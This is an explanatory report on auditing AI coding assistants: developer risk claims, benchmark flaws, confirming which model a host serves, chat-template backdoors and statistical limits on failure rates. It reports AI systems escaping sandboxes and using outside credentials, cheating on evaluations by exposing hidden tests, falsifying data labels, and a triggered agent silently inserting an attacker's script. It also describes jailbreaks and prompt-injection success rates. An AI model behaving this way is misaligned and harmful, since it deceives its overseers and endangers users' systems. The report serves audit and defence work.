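The third conclusion in the Opus 5.5 card is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, and the card refers readers to the August risk report for the argument. In that report, Anthropic argues from eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Its evidence that severe misalignment would have been noticed includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, and tests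 of the models themselves. Anthropic also names limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The August argument centres on Mythos 5 and a model labelled "Model 2", so applying it to Opus 5.5 requires a further inference. Anthropic's newer *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic also tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21%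 for Mythos 5.1 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

That is a large improvement on a relevant test. But the published risk report has redactions, and most of the people best placed to check the argument work for Anthropic. METR did not assess Opus 5.5's alignment. Anthropic also names a firm called Frontier Design as an outside evaluator, but that is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what the firm examined. One chapter of the risk report is Claude's own review of the assessment, which is hardly independent.

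Critics of earlier cards have raised the same worry. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, points out that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation infrastructure. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the models judging Opus 4.8's alignment were very similar to Opus 4.8 itself. It says the reassurance "outruns the evidence" in places, but does not allege that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

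The "low" risk rating is also a judgement rather than a measurement. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* reports that Anthropic rated the risk from the earlier Opus 4.8 "very low", and by the August risk report the rating was "low". A reader may conclude that Anthropic has set out an argument that others can criticise and that one worrying behaviour has become much rarer in its tests, but the card doesn't give a probability of catastrophe that an outsider could verify.

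### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Anthropic publishes a lot by industry standards, at least about its safety tests. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models, using 100 indicators such as whether a developer reveals the wages it pays for data labour.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. In the first edition, in October 2023, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues found an average of 37. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters in the 2025 scores, with top performers at around 75, a middle group at around 35 and low scorers at around 15. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14.

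The score fell from 58 to 40, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that this was the first change to the indicators since 2023, but it also argues that individual companies have become markedly less open. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Some of that drop must come from the new indicators, but the two totals alone aren't enough to tell how much.

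Scores also depend on who supplies the information. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the index team prepared the other six, including those for Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company that fills in its own report can disclose facts that the team could not find in public documents.

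The index measures disclosure, not safety. A developer that publishes a terrible safety test result is still being transparent, so IBM's score of 95 is no evidence that its model resists attack or lacks a backdoor. The index is more useful for showing an auditor which information will be hard to get. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, so readers are least likely to be able to check claims that depend on training records. However, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell to other businesses averaged around five times as many points as the others on "upstream" matters, which concern how a developer builds its model.

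### Three degrees of disclosure

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the usual example of a developer publishing results without explaining how to reproduce them. It gave scores on professional exams and other tests but, citing competition and safety, omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the computing power used in training, the construction of the dataset and the training method. Someone with access to GPT-4 could test whether its answers were as good as reported, but could not search the training data for the exam questions and had to rely on OpenAI's own check for overlap.

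Withholding of this kind is still common. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, despite a lengthy system card. Developers now write far more about their safety tests, but they do not necessarily reveal more about how they build the models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems in written steps before answering. DeepSeek released the weights and a description of its training method in January 2025, and in September *Nature* published a revised paper after eight experts reviewed it. According to *Nature*'s editorial on the paper, referees said it lacked information about safety, including how easily someone could build something unsafe on top of the model. They also raised the possibility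 that test questions had leaked into the training data. DeepSeek responded by adding a safety evaluation, more detail about the data and results on tests published after the model's release.

In the added safety material, DeepSeek rated the model's inherent safety as moderate, comparable to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and better when combined with an external system for controlling risky content. It acknowledged that jailbreaks could draw out dangerous instructions and that further training could weaken the model's protections. Because the weights are public, a reader can test these statements by running the same questions without the external system, or by fine-tuning the model and seeing how quickly it stops refusing.

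Peer review made DeepSeek answer referees it had not hired, who could demand missing tests and challenge weak explanations. But the referees did not retrain the model, and DeepSeek did not release the full training data, so readers still can't search that data for planted documents or confirm that a particular test question was absent.

Readers can check claims in the technical report for OLMo 3, a family of models that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, because the institute published the weights, training data, training code and intermediate versions saved during training. An auditor can search the data for questions from a test on which the model scored well, or for text resembling a suspected backdoor trigger, and can compare saved versions to see when a behaviour appeared. With enough money, they can also rerun part of the training to see whether it leads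 to a similar result.

A reader is in the strongest position when a model's weights, training data and training recipe are all published, but even these don't show that the model is safe. The data runs to trillions of tokens, so a search finds only what someone thinks to look for. Most auditors can't rerun all the training for the larger models, which leaves some doubt about whether the published recipe produced exactly these weights. Most inputs also remain untested, even with a complete record of the training.

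The extra disclosure matters to the agency mainly for the claim that nobody planted a trigger in the assistant. A report like GPT-4's gives the agency nothing it can use to check this. With R1's weights, the agency could search the model but not the training data, while a release like OLMo 3 would let it search both.

### When the benchmark is wrong

All of this assumes that the reported scores measure what they appear to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that gives a model real software problems and runs automatic tests on its solutions. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

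Automatic tests may reject a correct solution because they check for a detail that the task description doesn't include, or accept a solution that leaves the problem unfixed. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark in which 30% of tasks have faulty tests. Its success rate on the remaining tasks could be anywhere from 43% (30 of every 70), if it passed all the tasks with faulty tests, to 86% (60 of every 70), if it passed none of them. A model that scores 65% on the same benchmark could therefore be worse at programming than this one.

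High scores are also suspect when a benchmark contains broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%. A model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because their tests were too lenient or because it had seen the expected solutions in training.

When a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous, a low test score supports the argument. A test that rejects correct answers therefore makes the model look safer than it is. Buyers worry instead about scores that are too high, since they may be paying for ability the model lacks.

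A model can also exploit a benchmark whose tasks are sound. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR found that the final measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. A report that gave one number without its rule for counting cheating would have omitted the most important choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company lowered the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, after discovering that the model had reached some answers by unintended routes.

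These difficulties may be getting worse. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Questions to put to any report

Staufer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audit Cards* that every published evaluation should come with a short statement of the circumstances in which it was done. They drew on published research, interviews and governance frameworks to identify six things the statement should cover: who the auditors are, the scope of the evaluation, its methods, the resources and access available, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed it. Most of the existing reports they examined left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

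A reader can turn the proposal into questions and use them on a developer's own report as well as on an outsider's:

1. Who ran the tests, who paid them, and what would they lose by reporting a bad result?
2. Which claim did they test, on which version of the model, and with which safeguards switched on? The version matters because the reported model may not be the released one.
3. How did they choose and score the tasks, how hard did they try to bring out the behaviour, and what result would have changed the conclusion?
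4. What could they see and do, and for how long?
5. Could the developer edit the findings or stop their publication? METR let Anthropic review and edit its summary on Opus 5.5 before signing off on the final text, while METR needed the approval of OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish on GPT-5.6 Sol.
6. Who checked the work afterwards, did they see the redacted parts, and where does the developer publish corrections?

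The question about scope is the most likely to keep the agency from relying on a report's results. The agency wants to know whether fewer than 1 in 100 of the assistant's changes contain a serious security flaw, but a coding benchmark usually measures how often changes pass a set of tests. A change can pass every test and still leave a password where anyone can read it, so the agency will have to measure the rate of serious flaws itself, on its own code.

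## Confirming that the model examined is the model in use

The agency's fourth claim is that the model its programmers use is the one that auditors examined. All the other findings depend on this, because tests of one set of weights are not evidence about a service that runs a different set, even if both have the same name and developer.

Meta gave a public example in April 2025, when it released its open-weight Llama 4 models. A version of Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that this was a variant optimised for conversation, not the version released to the public. The variant's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was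 "a customized model to optimize for human preference", as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena tested the released version, that version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

The votes may all have been genuine, but they were for a model that buyers couldn't have. The entry's full name included the word "Experimental", so a careful reader had some warning. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that LMArena let providers test several private variants at once without having to release them, and that Meta was doing so just before the Llama 4 launch.

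### What shapes an answer besides the weights

Two services can also run the same weights and give different answers, because several other parts of a system affect what the user sees.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Chat template | Wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking and where the model's answer should begin |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts |
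| Numerical compression (quantisation) | Stores each weight less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its outputs |
| Sampling settings | Control how much chance there is in the choice of each token; the main one is the *temperature* |
| Serving software | Loads the weights, applies the template and settings, and interprets the output |
| Filters | Block or replace some inputs and outputs |
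| Tools | Let the model search, run commands or use other programs |

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much the template and the serving software can matter. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models. An engineer used it to run the published weights of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on about 4,000 requests that test tool calls, the structured messages with which a model asks to use a tool. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls on this test, and the vLLM copy produced 218.

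The engineer traced the gap to three faults. vLLM left out the part of the template that tells the model to begin its answer, the template garbled some empty messages, and vLLM discarded tool calls whose labels had an unexpected format. After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 without any retraining. Another 318 were still invalid, some of them because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service has a separate component that makes such calls impossible. An auditor who tested only that service would have measured the weights and the component together, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the component.

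Compression and settings can have effects of a similar size. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a comparison of companies that host gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On a mathematics competition, six hosts each had a median score of 93.3%, while Microsoft Azure had 80.0% and CompactifAI had 36.7%. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored requests for longer reasoning, and its score rose to 93.3% after Microsoft fixed this. CompactifAI sells highly compressed models, which Willison thinks helps explain its score.

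These tests all measured ability, but a safety finding can fail to carry over for the same reasons. An audit report should therefore list every item in the table, with version numbers.

### Hashes and signatures

If the agency downloads an open-weight model, it can check its copy with a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a standard program computes from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the code has 64 characters, however large the file is. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. The check has three steps:

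1. The auditor computes the hash of every file in the tested model and prints the hashes in the audit report.
2. The agency computes the hashes of the files it has downloaded.
3. The agency compares the two lists. If they match, it has exactly the files that the auditor tested. If a hash differs, so does the file, though the hash doesn't reveal what changed or whether the change matters.

The agency needs to get the published hashes from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. A *digital signature* makes this attack harder. The publisher creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file, and if the check succeeds,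 someone holding the private key signed exactly that file. The agency still has to confirm that the public key belongs to the publisher and trust that nobody has stolen the private key.

A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, and a valid signature shows who signed it, but the file may already have been unsound when the developer signed it. If someone planted a backdoor during training, the developer would sign the backdoored weights, and the agency's checks would pass. Thompson's doctored compiler would also have passed, because it was the official version.

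Compression makes the comparison harder, because a compressed file never has the same hash as the original. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original developers typically release weights at full precision, and members of the public make the compressed files that most people run. About 89.5% of the compressed models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, use a single-file format called GGUF, and these files circulate without signatures or any record of how they were made. The agency can avoid depending on a stranger's file by downloading the developer's original, checking its hash and compressing it on its own servers. The auditor should then test the compressed version, because the programmers will use that one.

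A hash check also verifies the file only at the time of the check. An intruder could replace it a week later, so the agency should repeat the check each time the server loads the model and restrict who can change the server.

### Malicious code in model files

Opening some model files can run malicious code on the computer. Python's "pickle" format, which people have used to share many models, allows a file to contain commands that run as soon as a program loads it. Formats that hold only numbers and labels, such as safetensors, avoid this. In 2024, a researcher disclosed that llama-cpp-python, a program for running models, could also execute an attacker's code placed in a chat template, and its developers released a fix.

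Hugging Face scans every model that users upload. Fogel and colleagues list four checks: a search for known malware, a search for unsafe loading commands, an analysis of model formats by the security company Protect AI, and a vulnerability scan by another company, JFrog. A clean result is useful evidence that a file won't run hostile code when the agency opens it, but not of how the model will behave, because none of the scanners was built to assess that.

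*Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, a study for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested backdoors placed in the chat templates of 18 models from seven families, with the weights left unchanged. When a user's message contained the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the trigger made models include a web address of the attacker's choice in their answers more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably decline. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans.

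In the longer paper by Fogel and colleagues, the wrong answers were fluent and plausible, so a user who didn't already know the facts would have had no reason to doubt them. The effect was much the same in four serving programs, although the researchers compared these on only three of the models. They also tried a coding agent, which is closer to what the agency wants to buy. In five trials with the trigger, the agent added an attacker's script to the web application it was building and didn't mention this in its explanation. In five trials without the trigger, the researchers found nothing wrong in the files it wrote. Five trials are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an altered template can produce the failure described in the agency's third claim without any change to the weights.

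A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so altering the template changes the file's hash. Other formats can store the two separately, in which case an auditor who hashes only the weights would miss the alteration. Unlike weights, a template is text that a programmer can read, and Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing it line by line with the developer's original. They consider this impractical at scale, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons and every customisation would raise an alarm. That is a problem for Hugging Face, which hosts more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but a small one for an agency that is checking one template and can ask about every line that differs. Before publication, Fogel and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither company committed to a fix.

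### Testing which model a service runs

The agency can't compute the hash of a model it rents. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that customers and outside auditors typically see only the interface that every other user sees. The host can save money by running a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises.

One answer reveals little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. An auditor can instead collect many answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and test whether both sets could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin worked out a practical way to do this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Their test compares every answer with every other answer and calculates

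D = (average match within the trusted set) + (average match within the service's set) − 2 × (average match between the sets).

The match between two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token or character. If both sets come from the same model, an answer should match those in the other set about as closely as it matches the rest of its own set, and D should be close to zero.

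Suppose the prompt asks for a colour in one word, so that a pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "red" three times and "blue" once, while the service answers "red" once and "blue" three times. Within each set, 3 of the 6 possible pairs match, an average of 0.5. Between the sets, 6 of the 16 pairs match, an average of 0.375. D is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.25.

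To find out whether 0.25 is large, the auditor shuffles the eight answers, deals them into two new sets of four and calculates D again. Of the 70 ways to deal them, 34 give a D of at least 0.25. Chance alone would produce a D this large about half the time, so the auditor has learned almost nothing. With 40 answers from each side in the same proportions, D is about 0.48, and fewer than 1 in 50,000 deals would give a D at least as large. The auditor could then be confident that the two sources differ.

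In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median *power* (the share of attempts in which it detects a real change) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. (A watermarked model leaves a statistical trace in its text so that others can recognise it.) Gao and colleagues then examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers with a different distribution from those of Meta's published weights, even after allowing for a common and mild form of compression. Each audit cost less than $1.

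Some of the differences were as large as substituting another model would produce, though the test can't show whether a company had done so. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect the outputs. The paper also states that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose services all passed, and that its authors didn't share the work with any of the companies before publication. They released their code, so readers can repeat the test.

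### Honest hosts also differ

After complaints about how Kimi K2 behaved on other companies' services, Moonshot began testing them against its own. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* used 4,000 requests and two measures. One is the share of a host's tool calls that are in a valid form. The other is how well the host agrees with Moonshot's service on *when* to call a tool, scored as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

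Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. Moonshot's service doesn't agree perfectly even with itself. In repeated runs of one version of Kimi K2, it averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%, so Moonshot treated anything above 80% as acceptable. These are some of the results for that version from 15 November 2025:

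| Host or software | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls in a valid form |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Above 80% | 100% |
| vLLM, run directly | Above 80% | 76.00% |
| Together | Above 80% | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Together's low share of valid calls is weak evidence of a swap, because vLLM, which is standard software, did only slightly better with the published weights. Nebius's result is harder to explain, since it made 644 tool calls where Moonshot's service made 1,274, but the cause could still be a faulty template or setting. Moonshot competes with the hosts it is grading, but it has published the scoring program and half of the test requests, so the hosts can check its figures.

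The company later replaced this test with a broader one. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the differences between hosts as widespread and sets out six checks, including the use of long mathematical answers to expose faults that shorter benchmarks miss. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight specialised chips each. This is far more computing than the statistical test of Gao and colleagues needs, but the results show the customer what has gone wrong, not just that something differs.

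The evidence of substitution is stronger for companies that resell access to closed models without the developer's permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 models sold by three of the services using *fingerprinting*, which means sending chosen questions and matching the answers to those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this test, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

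Zhang and colleagues caution that a drop in accuracy shows that a service doesn't reproduce the official model, but not why. They also treat a fingerprint that matches another model as evidence of substitution, not proof, and neither result establishes that the reseller meant to deceive. In safety tests, some resold versions scored nearly twice as high for harmful answers as the official model, while others scored lower. A researcher who tested safety through a reseller could therefore have published a finding that overstated or understated the official model's safety.

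### Catching a partial swap

A dishonest host may replace the model for only some requests. If 1 answer in 10 comes from a cheaper model, the average changes little, and honest differences in settings can hide the change. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the service and uses a trusted copy of the model to work out how improbable each answer is. Each answer then gets a score:

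z = (improbability of the answer − improbability expected from this model) / standard deviation.

An honest host's settings tend to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore recalculates the scores at many temperatures, keeps the temperature at which they add up to nearly zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on such answers, the auditor runs the trusted copy under 16 to 19 configurations that an honest host might plausibly use and counts how many each produces.

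The researchers tried this on 26 services that they had classed as honest, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. When 10% of answers came from a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. The 200 requests cost less than $0.16. When the researchers adjusted two older tests, including that of Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same range of honest configurations, neither ever detected a 10% swap in short answers.

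API-TAIL never detected a 10% swap, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model served from the developer's platform with ordinary user settings. A pass is therefore good evidence against most of the substitutes in the study, but weak evidence against a model closely related to the advertised one.

The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used on a closed model. For resold closed models, the developer's own service can replace the trusted copy. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests for substitution among models that include Claude and GPT. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses rather than the wording of its answers, because text-based tests can wrongly flag an honest provider. It detected the difference in all 630 pairs of models tested. Since a coding assistant depends on its tools, this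 approach may suit the agency better than comparing text.

If the agency rents directly from the developer, nobody else has a trusted copy of the model. Auditors can partly make up for this by saving a large set of answers from the version they examine, along with the prompts and settings they used. The agency can later send the same prompts and test for a difference in the answers. The prompts should look like everyday work. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test queries and send only those to the real model. The agency should also repeat the test at irregular intervals, since a pass is not evidence about which model will be in use later.

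### Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A cooperative host can offer stronger evidence than a statistical test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies hosts that compress models, swap them at random or evade benchmarks, and considers *trusted execution environments* as a remedy. These protected areas of a chip hold software and data that the computer's owner cannot ordinarily read or alter. In *hardware attestation*, the chip computes a hash of the software loaded into the protected area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the audit report.

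A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software. It identifies the model only if the software also checks the hash of the weights, and it covers the customer's answers only if they come from the protected area where that software runs. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key or found a way to tamper with the chip. The host needs suitable hardware and may lose some speed, so the agency should ask for a measurement of the slowdown on the model it intends to rent.

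A *zero-knowledge proof* of inference relies on mathematics instead of a protected chip. The host first publishes a *commitment*, a code that ties the host to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights, applied to the customer's input, produced that output. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, so the method suits closed models. The customer must still trust the cryptography and its implementation, and needs an auditor to confirm that the commitment matches the weights the auditor examined. Like a signature, a valid proof does not show that the weights are sound.

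However, the proofs take a lot of computation to produce. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such methods scaled too poorly for large language models, citing a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image-recognition network with 68 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in their study, has about 6,000 times as many parameters, and a language model repeats its calculation for every token it writes. The 2022 figure is too old to show how long a proof takes now, so a host that offers proofs today should state the time and cost per answer for the model it is selling.

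The two methods also differ in privacy, which matters to the agency because its fourth claim includes keeping outsiders from reading what its programmers send. A protected area can help with that because the messages can stay encrypted until they are inside it. A zero-knowledge proof of inference hides the host's weights from the customer, but the host still reads every message to compute the answer.

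## Testing behaviour and stating what the results support

Once the agency knows which model it is running, it can test how that model behaves. The agency's first claim was that fewer than 1 in 100 of the assistant's changes contain a serious security flaw. Suppose it gives the assistant 300 tasks, a security engineer reviews every change, and none has a serious flaw. The true rate is unlikely to be zero, so the agency needs to work out how high it could be.

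### The limit that a clean test supports

Let p be the probability that the model fails on one request, and suppose the n requests in the test are independent, so that the result of one reveals nothing about the next. The model passes a single request with probability 1 − p and passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean test would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make a clean test less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of

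(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1,500 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

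The agency's 300 clean changes are therefore only just enough for its first claim. If the engineer had found one flaw, the limit would have been about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, and the agency would have needed about 470 changes for the same claim.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the model has a 95% chance of being safe.

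The calculation also assumes that the engineer notices every flaw. If the engineer catches only half of them, the observed failure rate is half the true rate, so the limit doubles to 6/n and the agency needs 600 clean changes instead of 300. Repeating tasks also weakens the result. If the 300 changes came from 15 tasks that the assistant did 20 times each, and some tasks reliably lead to flaws while others never do, the agency has closer to 15 independent trials. The limit is then about 18%, which is too high to support the claim.

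### When the limit does not apply

The limit covers only requests like the ones in the test, and a small difference in the prompt can change the result a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026, the company's most capable at the time. It describes a test by Apollo Research in which the model could falsify data labels during a simulated research task. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, the model produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, which gives a limit of 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times the limit. The limit was calculated correctly, but applying it to users who don't explain the harm would greatly underestimate how often the model falsifies labels.

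Developers also retest their models on failures they have already found and fixed. This is sensible, but those prompts are no longer a random sample, so the 3/n limit does not bound the rate of new failures. A clean result shows only that the old failures have not come back.

The limit does not hold when an adversary chooses the inputs. A prompt that works may be one in a million among ordinary requests, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time and pass it on to others. For the agency, the obvious danger is the hidden-instruction attacks in its second claim, usually called *prompt injection*. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of working, 15 attempts would have about a 3% chance of at least one success. The security company Gray Swan instead used 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions, and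 estimated that chance at 8.5%. Both figures may be accurate, because they describe different attackers, but an intruder with two weeks would get far more than 15 attempts.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure, which is more than most testers can run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to get more information from each prompt. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses on one try may still produce a harmful answer once in 5,000 tries. The paper calls this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. A test that takes one answer per prompt will nearly always record a pass, even though some prompts have a higher elicitation probability than others.

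The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability q of every prompt in a test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q). Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is (the top 1 in 100, the top 1 in 1,000 and so on).
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use, and convert the score back to a probability.

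The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and the method assumes it is the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.034%, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 1.8%. The values of −ln q are 8 and 4, so it halves with each tenfold increase in rarity. Continuing the pattern gives:

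| Rarity of the prompt | −ln q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.034% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

An ordinary test with one answer to each of 1,000 of these prompts would probably have found no harmful answers. But the worst of 100,000 such prompts is forecast to get a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

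Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

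The forecasts depend on assumptions that an auditor has to check. The test prompts must come from the same source as the prompts in real use, so the forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. The ten highest scores must already lie in the part of the curve where the straight line holds, and a different sample of prompts can change those ten. Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, while leading models handle billions of requests a day.

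The method needs more than ordinary black-box access to be efficient. Most of the experiments used the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, which developers don't always reveal. An auditor who sees only finished answers has to ask each question repeatedly, and Jones and colleagues took 100 to 500 answers per prompt when they tried this. Such a forecast could be useful to the agency for rare accidental flaws in code. It can't support a claim about a planted trigger, because none of the test prompts would contain the trigger, so their scores would not reflect the risk.

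### What a failed attack measures

Failed attacks show that a given amount of effort was not enough, so the agency's second claim specifies skilled people working for two weeks.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of work, up to late 2025, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. The time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

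The longer time should reassure a buyer, because many people who would spend ten minutes trying to misuse a model won't spend a day. But the time needed depends on the attack methods known when the test was run as well as on the safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If an expert needed several hours to defeat a safeguard by hand, defeating the same safeguard may take much less time once someone has automated the work.

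For one of its tests, OpenAI's system card for Astra reports how the model's resistance varies with the number of attempts an attacker gets. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Readers can therefore look up the result for the budget that matches their own adversary. However, the results cover only one set of attackers, who worked against the model without the filters that OpenAI adds in production.

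### Low scores and weak elicitation

Auditors need to interpret a model's failure as cautiously as an attacker's failure. If a model can't complete a dangerous task in a test, it may lack the ability, or the elicitation may have been weak because the evaluator gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

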